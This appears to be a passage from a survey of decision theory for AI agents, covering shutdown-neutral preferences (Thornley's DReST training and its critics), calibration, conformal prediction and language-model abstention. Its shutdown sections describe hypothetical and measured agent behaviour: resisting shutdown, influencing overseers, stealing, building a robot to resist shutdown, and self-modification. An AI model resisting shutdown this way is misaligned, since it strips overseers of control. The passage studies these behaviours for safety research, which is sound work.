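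The remedy is to let her keep both options. The assistant can then fit several utility functions to her answers, assuming that she rejects an option only when another is better according to all of them. In one demonstration with two hidden utility functions, 100 such choices were enough for the assistant to recover both, up to changes of scale that leave the choices the same. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that their result about deferring to rational people extends to people with incomplete preferences only if the assistant stops assuming completeness.

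Deferring to a person helps her less if her preferences have gaps. She will not choose an option that is worse on every scale, but the assistant cannot predict which of two incomparable options she will pick, and it shouldn't treat her pick as evidence that she prefers it. She may also say "I can't choose" because the difference is too small to notice, and checking for this takes further questions, which add to the work of collecting data.

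### Preferences only between lives of the same length

In the assistance game, the person has incomplete preferences. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives a reason to want the agent to have them. Its three theorems show that agents that satisfy some innocuous-looking conditions, including completeness, will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their own shutdown button, even when they must give up something else they value to do so. If an agent is indifferent between a short working life and a long one, any improvement to either breaks the tie and gives the agent a reason to seek or resist shutdown. An improvement need not have this effect if the agent finds the two incomparable.

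This is why Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between *trajectories* of the same length, where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent up to its shutdown. No improvement to a trajectory, however large, should make the agent prefer it to one of a different length. The choice between two careers is different, because a small raise does not settle it but a large enough one would.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference between them if it sometimes chooses each. A trainer can therefore create a lack of preference between trajectories of different lengths by getting the agent to choose between them at random.

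This raises an obvious worry. An agent that chooses at random between a short life and a long one might also choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world never chooses a length outright. Whatever it does, it must give every possible length at least a tiny probability, because an agent that updates in the usual way can never raise a probability of zero. It is really choosing between lotteries over trajectories, and those lotteries all include the same lengths. The following example is Thornley's, with patches in place of paperclips:

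| | Chance of early shutdown | Patches if early | Chance of late shutdown | Patches if late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

Resisting shutdown takes time the agent could have used to install a patch, but it makes late shutdown much more likely. An agent that maximised the expected number of patches would resist. Thornley's agent should allow shutdown, because it then installs one more patch whether shutdown comes early or late.

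The proof has two main steps. The first shows that the agent has no preference between two lotteries unless they include exactly the same lengths. Thornley derives this from the gap between trajectories and three further conditions. One is Negative Dominance, which Tarsney and colleagues also use in their argument against gaps in value. The second is that the agent's preferences contain no cycles. The third is that if the agent ranks any two lotteries that share only some of their lengths, it must also prefer any option that is very likely to turn out better and never turns out worse. Those preferences would form a cycle, much as Francis and Gustafsson's three gambles do, which the second condition rules out. The agent therefore cannot rank lotteries that share only some of their lengths.

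The second step assumes that an agent will not give anything up to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference between. In Thornley's example, a wheel decides which flavour a customer gets at an ice-cream shop. If she has no preference among the flavours, she will not bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Together the two steps imply *Neutrality*, the condition that an agent always chooses one lottery over another if the first is at least as good for every possible length and better for some length.

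The agent will then never resist shutdown as long as resisting always leaves it worse off. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, because resistance takes time, energy and computing power. One exception is an agent that would see successful resistance as a sign of its power. If it expected to install ten patches instead of two after resisting and surviving, resisting would be better in the late case and worse in the early one, so Neutrality would not settle the choice.

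With transitivity and a weak form of independence, Thornley derives a stronger result. The agent chooses lottery X over lottery Y whenever

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l),

where the sums run over the possible lengths l, X_l is what X yields if the agent's life has length l, and u_l is the agent's utility function for lives of that length. An expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length given its choice. Thornley's agent leaves these probabilities out, so it behaves as if it could not affect when it shuts down. In the example, allowing scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. The agent can still invest for the future: it would give up $1 now for $3 later, since it ignores only its influence on the timing of shutdown.

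This formula ranks any two lotteries with the same finite set of lengths. In use, the agent meets only such lotteries, so its preferences among its actual options are complete. Gaps in its preferences matter during training, where they shape how the agent later treats probabilities, so it is less important whether they close as choices accumulate.

### Whether gaps are enough

Incomplete preferences do not by themselves support the second step. Suppose an agent follows the unanimity rule with a set of utility functions that each count patches and add a bonus b for late shutdown. The functions differ only in b, and the set includes every positive and negative value of it. This agent has exactly the gaps that Thornley wants. It ranks lives of the same length by the number of patches, and no number of patches makes it rank a long life against a short one.

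In the example, allowing shutdown is now worth 1.2 + 0.1b and resisting is worth 1.8 + 0.9b. Resisting is better if b is above −0.75 and worse if b is below that, so the agent has no preference and may resist. The agent violates the assumption about paying to shift probability, because the shift is worth paying for under some of its utility functions. A person torn between two careers might also reasonably pay to improve the odds of one.

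Thornley replies that training will discourage such payments. If an agent spends its user's money to influence which of two identical cups of coffee it gets, the trainer will correct it. But the user is indifferent between identical cups, so this correction trains the agent to handle ties. The agent might not carry the habit over to gaps, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### A reward for varied lengths

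Ordinary reinforcement learning will not create the gap, because in the standard setting some fixed choice in each situation always does as well as any random one. Thornley and co-authors designed a reward called *DReST*, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, to make random choice pay. The agent goes through the same situation many times. In run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

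Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a life of that length. Dividing by m removes the usual advantage of a longer life. The exponent compares how often the agent has chosen this length with how often it would have done so if it chose all lengths equally often.

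Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in all of its first four runs, two more than in an even split. A fifth long run earns 0.9² = 0.81 times the normal reward, while a short run earns 0.9⁻², or about 1.23 times. The agent cannot see or remember its earlier choices, so it cannot deliberately alternate. Over 32 runs, an agent that collected everything it could would average about 0.50 per run if it always chose the same length, and about 1.02 if it chose by tossing a fair coin.

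In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested the reward on simple agents in *gridworlds*, small mazes where an agent moves from square to square collecting coins. Each maze has a button that delays shutdown. In a typical maze, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 before the normal shutdown time, or press the button and have time to reach a coin worth 4.

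They scored the agents in two ways. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it chose. *Neutrality*, as a score, is the entropy of its choice of length,

−Σ P(l) · log₂ P(l),

which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it divides its choices evenly between two. The agents learned to do well on both scores, but they learned each maze separately and did not have to cope with new ones.

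### New mazes and language models

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used neural networks and tested them on mazes they had not seen. They trained each agent for 100 million steps with one of two standard algorithms, PPO or A2C, and compared DReST with an ordinary reward for coins:

| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
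| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

In a single maze with two lengths, a neutrality of 0.75 would mean choosing one length about 79 per cent of the time, so these agents still favoured particular lengths. They were also more useful than the ordinary agents in the new mazes, although the ordinary agents had done better in the training mazes. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing randomly kept the DReST agents from fitting the training mazes too closely.

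They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written versions of the coin problem. In 1,000 new versions with larger coins, the DReST model chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times, and never chose a worse option of either length. A model trained on the ordinary reward chose the best long option every time.

These results give some evidence that the DReST model has a preferential gap between the long and short options rather than indifference. The long option's coin was worth between 1 and 25 more than the short option's, depending on the problem, and an indifferent agent would have chosen the long option because of that difference. The DReST model still chose the two options almost equally often, with an average neutrality of 0.97.

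A further test gave the models a chance to influence a human overseer and so make a long life more likely. The ordinary model did so 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent. This is only weak support for the theorem's prediction that a neutral agent will never give anything up for such influence, because a model that had merely learned to answer at random would have done so about 50 per cent of the time.

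A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test. It trains two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts about everyday tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each prompt offers a better and a worse result by the normal shutdown time, and a better and a worse result with extra time. The test prompts involve different tasks.

The training prompts contain no probabilities, but a second set of 500 test prompts does, and it lets the model change them by accepting lower scores. In one prompt, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. The speech will score 4 if shutdown comes early, which has a 60 per cent chance, and 9 if it comes late, which has a 40 per cent chance. The model can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30 per cent, but the effort lowers the two scores to 3 and 8. This raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that maximised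 expected score would make the effort. A neutral model would not, because the effort lowers the speech's score whether shutdown comes early or late.

| Model | Neutrality | Average probability of paying | Prompts where paying is the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 0.009 | 0.620 | 59.4% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.998 | 0.297 | 0.6% |
| Llama, before | 0.709 | 0.418 | 53.0% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.999 | 0.227 | 0.0% |

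Both trained models fell well below 50 per cent, which random answering would not explain. They were also reluctant to pay even though their training prompts never mentioned payment or probability. This is the best evidence so far that training can make agents satisfy the assumption, which preference gaps alone do not guarantee.

Under the theorem, the probability of paying should be zero, but for these models it is still above zero. A model that always gave its most likely answer would almost never pay. But developers often have language models sample answers according to their probabilities, and a model used that way would pay in between a fifth and a third of cases.

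Control prompts also suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen tended to change the shutdown probabilities when this raised its score at both times, and was close to indifferent when the change did not affect its score. Llama tended not to change them even when doing so would have raised its score at both times. It seems to have learned something closer to a rule against changing the shutdown time. This behaviour may be just as safe, but the theorem does not explain it.

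### How complete the models' preferences were before training

The "before" rows roughly measure how complete the models' preferences already were. Qwen chose extra time with an average probability of 99.5 per cent, so by Thornley's behavioural definition it had a nearly complete preference for longer lives. Llama's average was 79 per cent, and its neutrality score of 0.709 seems to show a large gap in its preferences.

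But some of Llama's randomness was probably noise. Its usefulness before training was 0.944, so it sometimes chose the worse of two results available in the same time. It is unlikely that Llama found a better memo and a worse one incomparable. The prompts also required the models to choose exactly one option, so a model could show a gap in its preferences only by choosing inconsistently. Measuring completeness this way requires adding a small-improvement test or letting the model answer that it has no preference.

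### What neutrality costs

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that neutral agents give up too much performance. The usefulness score doesn't measure this loss, because it compares an agent only with others that chose the same length. In the maze with coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent presses the button and collects 4. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3, yet both have a usefulness of 1. If the larger coin were worth 100, the averages would be 100 and 51. Thorstad points out that the size of the loss has no upper limit. With two lengths, it is never more than half of what the ordinary agent collects, but with ten, an agent that spread its choices evenly would choose the best length only a tenth of the time.

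Thorstad compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for tax evasion. Either the authorities will jail you or they won't, and in both cases you would be better off with the money, so you should not pay. The argument is bad because paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already answered a similar objection. The argument fails for the taxpayer because she prefers paying and staying free to keeping the money and going to jail. The neutral agent has no preference between a longer life and a shorter one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. But Thornley's answer doesn't address Thorstad's complaint, because the agent's users may care a great deal about whether it keeps working.

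One of Thornley's examples shows that the loss can exceed half. An agent that earns money for its user can either work for $1, which leaves it a 99 per cent chance of staying in operation and earning another $100, or steal $2, which leaves it a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Working brings in $100 on average and stealing $3, but the neutral agent steals because it ends up with a dollar more whether it is shut down early or late. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down, retrain it to care about not stealing, and do the same for each new fault. This is an advantage over an agent that resists correction, but retraining works only if people notice the fault before it does too much damage.

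Neutral agents may also resist shutdown indirectly, by making plans that depend on news they have not yet received. Suppose an agent will have earned $2 by the time of an early shutdown. With probability 0.5 it gets bad news, after which it will stay in operation but earn nothing more. Otherwise it gets good news and could earn another $3, but people will probably shut it down first. Its overall chance of getting good news and lasting long enough to earn the money is only 0.1. Before the news arrives, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the news is good, which raises that chance to 0.4. The robot doesn't change the agent's earnings if shutdown comes early. If shutdown comes late, the agent's average earnings rise from $2.50 to $3.33, because a late shutdown is now more likely to follow good news.

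If the agent gives the two lengths equal weight, it will build the robot whenever doing so costs less than about 42 cents. Thornley expects that such commitments will usually cost more than they are worth, and that an agent that does make them will choose the cheapest method, which people will often find easy to spot.

The same feature makes neutral agents violate independence. This exposes them to money pumps, and so may give them a motive to change their own preferences. Thornley accepts this concern, and his main reply is that self-modification is difficult, takes a lot of resources and is easy to notice.

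### Whether a request to shut down is enough

Thorstad also doubts that agents need this kind of training. In Thornley's 2024 theorems, the agent decides what to do about the button before anyone has asked it to shut down. But an agent that would otherwise prefer to keep running may prefer to stop once someone asks, just as Thorstad's dog drops something he wants to eat when told to. The request is evidence that continuing to run could be disastrous, and an agent that cares what people want has another reason to comply.

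The first of these reasons also leads an assistant to defer in the assistance game, and it has the same limits here. A request changes the agent's estimate only if the agent is unsure what is best and trusts the person's judgment. If training has left the agent with a goal such as making paperclips, her wishes may not matter to it at all. The two-level utility that puts obedience first removes the need to persuade the agent, but the trainers then have to instil obedience.

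Thornley's proposal is meant as a backstop for agents whose other goals have turned out badly. Thorstad replies that even if agents do not always do what people want, it takes a strong assumption to conclude that they would cause a catastrophe after people had emphatically warned them not to. How much performance is worth giving up for the backstop depends largely on how likely such agents are.

It also depends on whether the gap is easier to instil than good goals. Thornley gives two reasons to expect this: the condition is simple, and trainers can directly observe which length an agent chose, so they are unlikely to reward the wrong thing. Cullen and colleagues plan to compare how well the gap and other conditions carry over to unfamiliar situations. So far they have tested the gap only on small mazes and multiple-choice questions.

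## How sure an agent must be before it acts

An agent that defers whenever it is unsure will rarely get anything done, so it needs a standard for when to act. In the patch example, given the payoffs, applying the patch is better than asking only when p is above 8/13, or about 0.62.

In general, suppose that acting on a claim gains G over the safer option if the claim is true and loses L if it is false. Acting has the higher expected utility when

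p > L / (L + G).

How confident an agent must be before it acts depends on the decision. When it compares applying the patch with asking, G is 5 and L is 8. If an incompatible patch did 1,000 units of damage instead of 10, the agent would have to be 99.5 per cent sure of compatibility before it preferred applying to asking. If the damage were only 3 units, 17 per cent would be enough.

### Belief and the lottery paradox

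No agent can weigh every possibility each time it acts, so it would still be convenient to treat any claim with a probability above a fixed level, such as 0.99, as true. But this rule can produce contradictory beliefs, as Henry Kyburg's *lottery paradox* showed in 1961. Suppose the patch agent has 1,000 patches and knows that exactly one is faulty, but not which. Each patch has a 0.999 probability of being sound, so the agent believes each one is sound. Together, these beliefs imply that all 1,000 are sound, which the agent knows is false. A higher threshold doesn't help, because a larger batch leads to the same contradiction.

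An agent that maximises expected utility avoids the paradox because it never turns the probabilities into beliefs. Each patch has a 0.999 probability of being sound, but whether the agent should install it also depends on how much harm the faulty one would do. If a sound patch is worth 10 and the faulty one is worth −10, installing a patch is worth 9.98 on average, and the agent should install them all. If the faulty one is worth −100,000, installing a patch loses about 90 on average, and the agent should install none.

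The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb proposed a way to keep beliefs without the contradiction. In his *stability theory*, the agent's beliefs all follow from one claim that stays probable whatever compatible information arrives. In symbols, a set of states X is stable if

P(X | E) > 1/2

for every event E that has positive probability and overlaps X. When there are finitely many states, this has a simple test. Unless X has probability 1, each state in X must be more probable than all the states outside X put together.

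In the batch of patches, each state has a different patch as the faulty one, and each state has a probability of 0.001. If X leaves out even one state, the probability outside X is at least 0.001, and no state inside X has a higher probability than that. Only the full set is stable, so the agent does not believe that any particular patch is sound.

Stable sets are nested, like the sets that define robust belief. But a robust belief requires every state inside the set to be infinitely more likely than every state outside it, while Leitgeb's agent has ordinary probabilities. If it gives accurate logs a probability of 0.9, delayed logs 0.07 and altered logs 0.03, then "the logs are accurate" is stable, because 0.9 is more than the other two combined. The agent can believe this and still pay 0.01 for insurance that yields 1,000 if the logs are faulty, which an agent with strict priorities would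 refuse. In Leitgeb's account, stability determines what the agent may take for granted in its reasoning, but whether it should hedge still depends on the payoffs.

Stability also depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. If it asks only whether patch 17 is the faulty one, there are two states, sound (probability 0.999) and faulty (0.001), and "patch 17 is sound" becomes stable. Leitgeb accepts this dependence on context. A designer could therefore change what a program believes by describing the same problem in more or less detail.

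### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another way to stop hedging is to treat every probability below some cutoff as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in the eighteenth century as an answer to the St Petersburg game. In this game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays 2ⁿ ducats if the first heads comes on toss n. Each possible n adds 1 ducat to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, though few people would pay much to play. The naturalist Buffon proposed a cutoff of one in 10,000, roughly the chance, by his tables, that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. With this cutoff the game is worth 13 ducats, because the chance that the first heads comes on toss 14 is one in 16,384, and the chance is smaller still for every later toss.

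One objection is that the agent can make a probability small by splitting an event into parts. A one-in-1,000 chance that a patch will corrupt a file is above Buffon's cutoff. But if the fault could affect any of 100 files, the chance for each file is one in 100,000, and an agent that considers the files separately will ignore the fault.

Small risks also add up over many acts, as in Huemer's objection to risk thresholds. Learning creates a further difficulty because it can raise a probability above the cutoff. Suppose a fault would cost 10 million and can happen only if a coin lands heads, in which case its chance is 1.5 in 10,000. Before the toss, its chance is 0.75 in 10,000, which is below the cutoff, so an agent that considers only this fault will not pay even 1 for insurance. If the coin lands heads, the chance rises above the cutoff and the agent will pay up to 1,500.

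Finally, an agent that ignores a state may choose an act that is worse than another in that state and equal to it in all others. The agent can avoid this by using the state to break ties, but it then faces the problems of strict priority.

Defenders of a cutoff reply that without one, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough loss can outweigh everything else. This is a serious problem when losses have no limit. For the patch agent, whose utilities run from −10 to 10, a chance of one in 10,000 can change an act's expected utility by at most 0.002, so a cutoff does little harm but is hardly needed.

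### Demanding more confidence when more is at stake

The payoff threshold L/(L + G) depends on the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain, not on their size. Hill thinks size should matter too. In his example, an urn contains black and white balls in an unknown proportion. Someone has drawn a ball 15 times, replacing it each time, and nine of the draws were black. Hill considers two bets on the next draw, with payoffs in dollars and utility proportional to money:

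| Bet | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 15 | −10 |
| Large | 1.5 million | −1 million |

Either bet is worth taking when the probability of black is above 0.4. An agent with a single probability must therefore accept both or refuse both. An agent that applies the unanimity rule to one fixed credal set must do the same or have no preference about either. Hill thinks an agent can reasonably prefer the small bet to not betting and have no preference about the large one. A standard statistical test supports his view. If only 40 per cent of the balls were black, nine or more black draws out of 15 would happen about 9.5 per cent of the time. That is enough to reject 40 per cent at the lax 10 per cent significance level, but not at the stricter 5 per cent level that a million-dollar loss might call for.

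Hill gives the agent a nested family of credal sets, each representing a level of confidence. The agent chooses a set according to the stakes and applies the unanimity rule to it. We could build such a family from Walley's model by letting s, the number of unseen extra draws, grow with the stakes. With s = 2, the probability of black runs from 0.53 to 0.65, and the agent accepts the small bet. With s = 10, it runs from 0.36 to 0.76, and the agent cannot rank the large bet against not betting.

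This breaks independence, since a one-in-100,000 chance of the large bet is worth the same as the small bet in every state. It can also break transitivity, because the agent may prefer two small bets to one, three to two, and so on up to 100,000, which together equal the large bet, but not prefer the large bet to nothing. Hill's axioms allow preferences to disappear as the stakes rise, but not to reverse or form a cycle.

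Hill leaves open what counts as the stakes, and the answer determines whether this chain of preferences arises. If the stakes are the largest difference between the two acts, each step in the chain involves only $15, and someone could sell the agent the large bet in 100,000 pieces. If the stakes are the worst possible outcome, they rise along the chain, and the agent stops having a preference partway.

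An agent that has to choose anyway can, in Hill's terms, respect its confidence by using only beliefs that are firm enough for the stakes, or go on hunches by using every belief, however weak. A patch agent with a best estimate of 2/3 would apply the patch on a hunch. If it respected its confidence by applying maxmin to the range from 0.4 to 0.8, it would ask.

Combining maxmin with stakes can bring back cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent's best estimate of an event's probability is 0.6, but it considers every probability from 0.4 to 0.8 when it could lose 2,000. It can choose a sure 500, a mild bet that pays 1,000 if the event happens and 0 if not, or a risky bet that pays 4,100 if the event happens and loses 2,000 if not. The agent prefers the sure 500 to the risky bet, whose lowest expected value is 440. It prefers the risky bet to the mild one, whose lowest expected value is 400. But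 when it compares the mild bet with the sure 500, neither option can lose money, so it uses 0.6, values the mild bet at 600 and prefers it. Hill shows that the agent can avoid such cycles by assigning stakes to each act separately instead of to each pair.

A Bayesian can explain many real cases more simply, because losing a million dollars is usually far more than 100,000 times as bad as losing ten. Hill's example rules out this explanation by making utility proportional to money. That leaves the view that an agent should require stronger evidence as the stakes rise, and the designer has to decide how much stronger.

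### What calibration guarantees

All these rules need probabilities that bear some relation to what happens. A forecaster is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on 70 per cent of the days to which it gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. If f(X) is the forecast for case X, and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, calibration means that

E[Y | f(X) = v] = v

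for every forecast v. An agent that maximises expected utility and knows only the forecast can then do no better than to treat it as correct.

Calibration alone does not determine what an agent should do, because a calibrated forecast can be coarse. Suppose two thirds of all patches are compatible. A forecaster that gives every patch a probability of 2/3 is calibrated, and the patch agent will apply them all, earning 3.33 per patch. Another forecaster, also calibrated, might give half the patches a 90 per cent chance of being compatible and the rest a 43 per cent chance. An agent that trusts it will apply the first half, ask about the rest and earn about 4.5 per patch.

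Forecasts may also be only partly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives half the patches a probability of 0.8 and the rest 0.5, and the agent knows only that the overall average, 0.65, is right. If it trusts the individual forecasts, it will apply the first half and ask about the rest, expecting to earn 3.75 per patch. But the true shares could be 0.3 and 1, and it would then earn only 0.5. If it applies every patch, it earns 3 whatever the true shares are.

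*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) derives the policy that does best in the worst case consistent with what the agent knows about a forecaster's errors. If the forecasts are right on average within certain ranges, the agent should act on the average for each range, as in the example. But it can take each forecast at face value if the forecaster is *decision-calibrated*, meaning that, for each act, its forecasts are right on average across the cases where they favor that act. For the patch agent, that gives three conditions: the forecasts must be right on average above 8/13, between 2/7 and 8/13, and below 2/7. Adding further conditions does not change the policy.

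Decision calibration is much easier to achieve than full calibration, which needs data that grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. However, decision calibration holds only for particular payoffs. If an incompatible patch became more damaging, the agent would apply patches over a narrower range of forecasts, and the forecasts in that range might not be right on average. A designer who knows the possible payoffs in advance can calibrate one forecaster for all of them.

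Kiyani and colleagues tested a neural network's forecasts on two decisions, how many staff a bike-sharing scheme needs and how much to invest in Californian housing. They compared trusting the forecasts with a robust policy based on a partial guarantee that this kind of training provides approximately. The table gives average utilities:

| Test outcomes | Bikes: trust | Bikes: robust | Housing: trust | Housing: robust |
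|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for the robust policy | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst case for trusting | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

On real data, acting robustly lowered utility by 2 per cent in one task and 4 per cent in the other. It raised utility by 5 and 7 per cent under the outcomes that were worst for an agent that trusted the forecasts. The researchers constructed those outcomes, so the test does not show how often a forecaster would encounter similar ones.

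### Acting on a set of predictions

A forecaster can also report a set of outcomes instead of a probability. A *prediction set* C(X) comes with the guarantee that

P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α might be 0.05. *Conformal prediction* builds such sets by checking a model against examples with known answers and making the sets large enough to include the right answer in about 95 per cent of them. The guarantee holds for new cases of the same kind, however poor the model is. A poor model just produces larger sets.

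Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, ask what such prediction sets are useful for. Their agent states a minimum utility for each case. This minimum must hold at least 95 per cent of the time, and the agent aims to make it as high as possible on average. If the agent knows only the prediction sets, its best policy in the worst case is to choose the act whose lowest utility across the outcomes in the set is highest. They also prove that, with well-designed sets, no policy achieves the agent's aim better than this rule.

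The goal differs from maximising expected utility. Suppose a patch has a 0.9 probability of being compatible. Any set with a 95 per cent chance of containing the outcome must then include both the patch being compatible and it being incompatible, so the act with the best worst case is to hold off. An agent that maximised expected utility would apply the patch, for an expected gain of 8.

In an experiment with chest X-rays, a model classified lungs as normal or as showing pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity, and a policy then chose between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and more tests. A policy that treated the model's recalibrated probabilities as correct had the highest average utility, but chose no action for over 60 per cent of COVID-19 cases. With α at 0.02, Kiyani and colleagues' method reduced that share to below 10 per cent and lowered average utility by less than 5 per cent. In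 a film-recommendation task with α at 0.05, the method made 75 per cent fewer recommendations of films that users rated 1 or 2, and average utility fell by 15 per cent.

The rule ignores what happens outside the set, so it shares a weakness with ignoring small probabilities. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, consider an agent that cares about expected loss. In terms of utility, the lowest expected value of an act is its worst utility inside the set or, if something worse can happen outside,

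(1 − α) × (worst utility inside) + α × (worst utility outside).

Wang and Dobriban's formula is maxmin expected utility, with a credal set containing every distribution that gives the prediction set a probability of at least 1 − α. Suppose the prediction set contains only "compatible", α is 0.05, and an incompatible patch would do 1,000 units of damage. An agent that considered only the prediction set would apply the patch. The formula assigns a value of −40.5 to applying the patch and 4.65 to asking, so an agent that follows it asks.

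The X-ray experiment was repeated with the original losses and again with the losses for severe errors multiplied by ten. With the original losses, the newer method and the earlier one had similar worst-case losses. With the higher losses, the earlier method did much worse as α grew, while the newer one stayed stable and almost eliminated the critical mistakes. The theory behind the newer method assumes that each individual case has at least a 1 − α chance of falling in its set, but conformal prediction guarantees this only on average.

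A policy that recommends surgery for 5 per cent of patients, and is wrong every time, can still meet a guarantee that covers 95 per cent of patients overall. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, therefore require the guarantee to hold separately for each act, among the cases where the policy chooses it. On the X-rays, with α at 0.05, theirs was the only method tested that achieved this for every act. It recommended quarantine for 2.72 per cent of patients, while the other methods never recommended it. It also made fewer critical errors, though its worst-case utility was slightly lower than the original method's. Its sets contained 3.37 of the four diagnoses on average, and the original method's contained 3.25, so neither usually narrowed the diagnosis much.

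### Whether language models act on their confidence

A language model faces the same problem when it must choose between answering a question and abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule that gives 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being right is above the threshold τ. To follow this rule, a model must have a usable estimate of that probability and compare it with τ.

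Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost λ points, with λ as high as 100. Answering has a positive expected score when confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 91 per cent for a penalty of 10. The table shows results for four of their ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The scores are scaled for the size of the penalty.

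| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Decisions that fit stated confidence | Score | Score with the threshold imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.670 | 0.580 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (thinking) | 0.761 | 0.474 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.772 | 0.786 | 27% | −0.842 | −0.185 |

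The models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose, and telling them to use their confidence changed little. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful confidence estimates but don't act on them. Imposing the threshold raised every score, but all of them stayed below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining, so the confidence estimates were also a problem on these questions.

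The wording of a prompt can affect abstention more than the payoffs do. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 short factual questions, using subsets for some comparisons. The prompt stated a threshold t, and the model earned t points for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At t = 0.75, adding an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With that instruction in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it.

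Moon also told the models the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule. Poor self-knowledge cannot explain that result. The models' stated confidence also had little influence on their decisions. They were only 6 percentage points more likely to answer when it was above the threshold than when it was below.

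Larger models seem to respond somewhat more to the threshold. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as it rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. Wu and colleagues found that frontier models chose better when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

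GPT-5 mini responded to a higher reward for abstaining but not to a higher penalty for wrong answers. *I-CALM* (2026) offered it 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and 41.8 per cent of its answers were wrong. With a penalty of −100, the model should answer only when it is more than 99.4 per cent sure, but 42.5 per cent of its answers were still wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 cut the figure to 28.5 per cent, although with that reward the model should not have answered at all.

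Confidence appears to have some effect on whether a model abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 four-choice questions and a fifth option to abstain, and models the chance of abstaining as a function of confidence and difficulty. Moon summarizes research on this point as showing that confidence predicts abstention and, in one model, causes it. The test's prompt included the phrase "better to be safe than sorry" but gave no payoffs. A model could therefore abstain when its confidence was low without being able to adjust its threshold to the stakes.

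Training with penalties for wrong answers can teach a model to answer almost every question or almost none, instead of answering only when its confidence passes a threshold. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right on about 70 per cent of the problems it answered. With a penalty of about 3, it still answered 94 per cent of new problems, and its accuracy on the training problems rose enough to make answering worthwhile. With a penalty of nearly 10, it abstained on at least 99 per cent, including every problem it had solved eight times out of eight before training.

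A designer can instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its answer was correct, adjusted the resulting probability using questions with known answers, and accepted the answer only if the probability was above t. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at t = 0.5. But when Moon fitted the adjustment on one set of questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the prompt at t = 0.75. An external threshold makes the decision rule reliable, but the probabilities still have to be calibrated for the questions the model will be asked.

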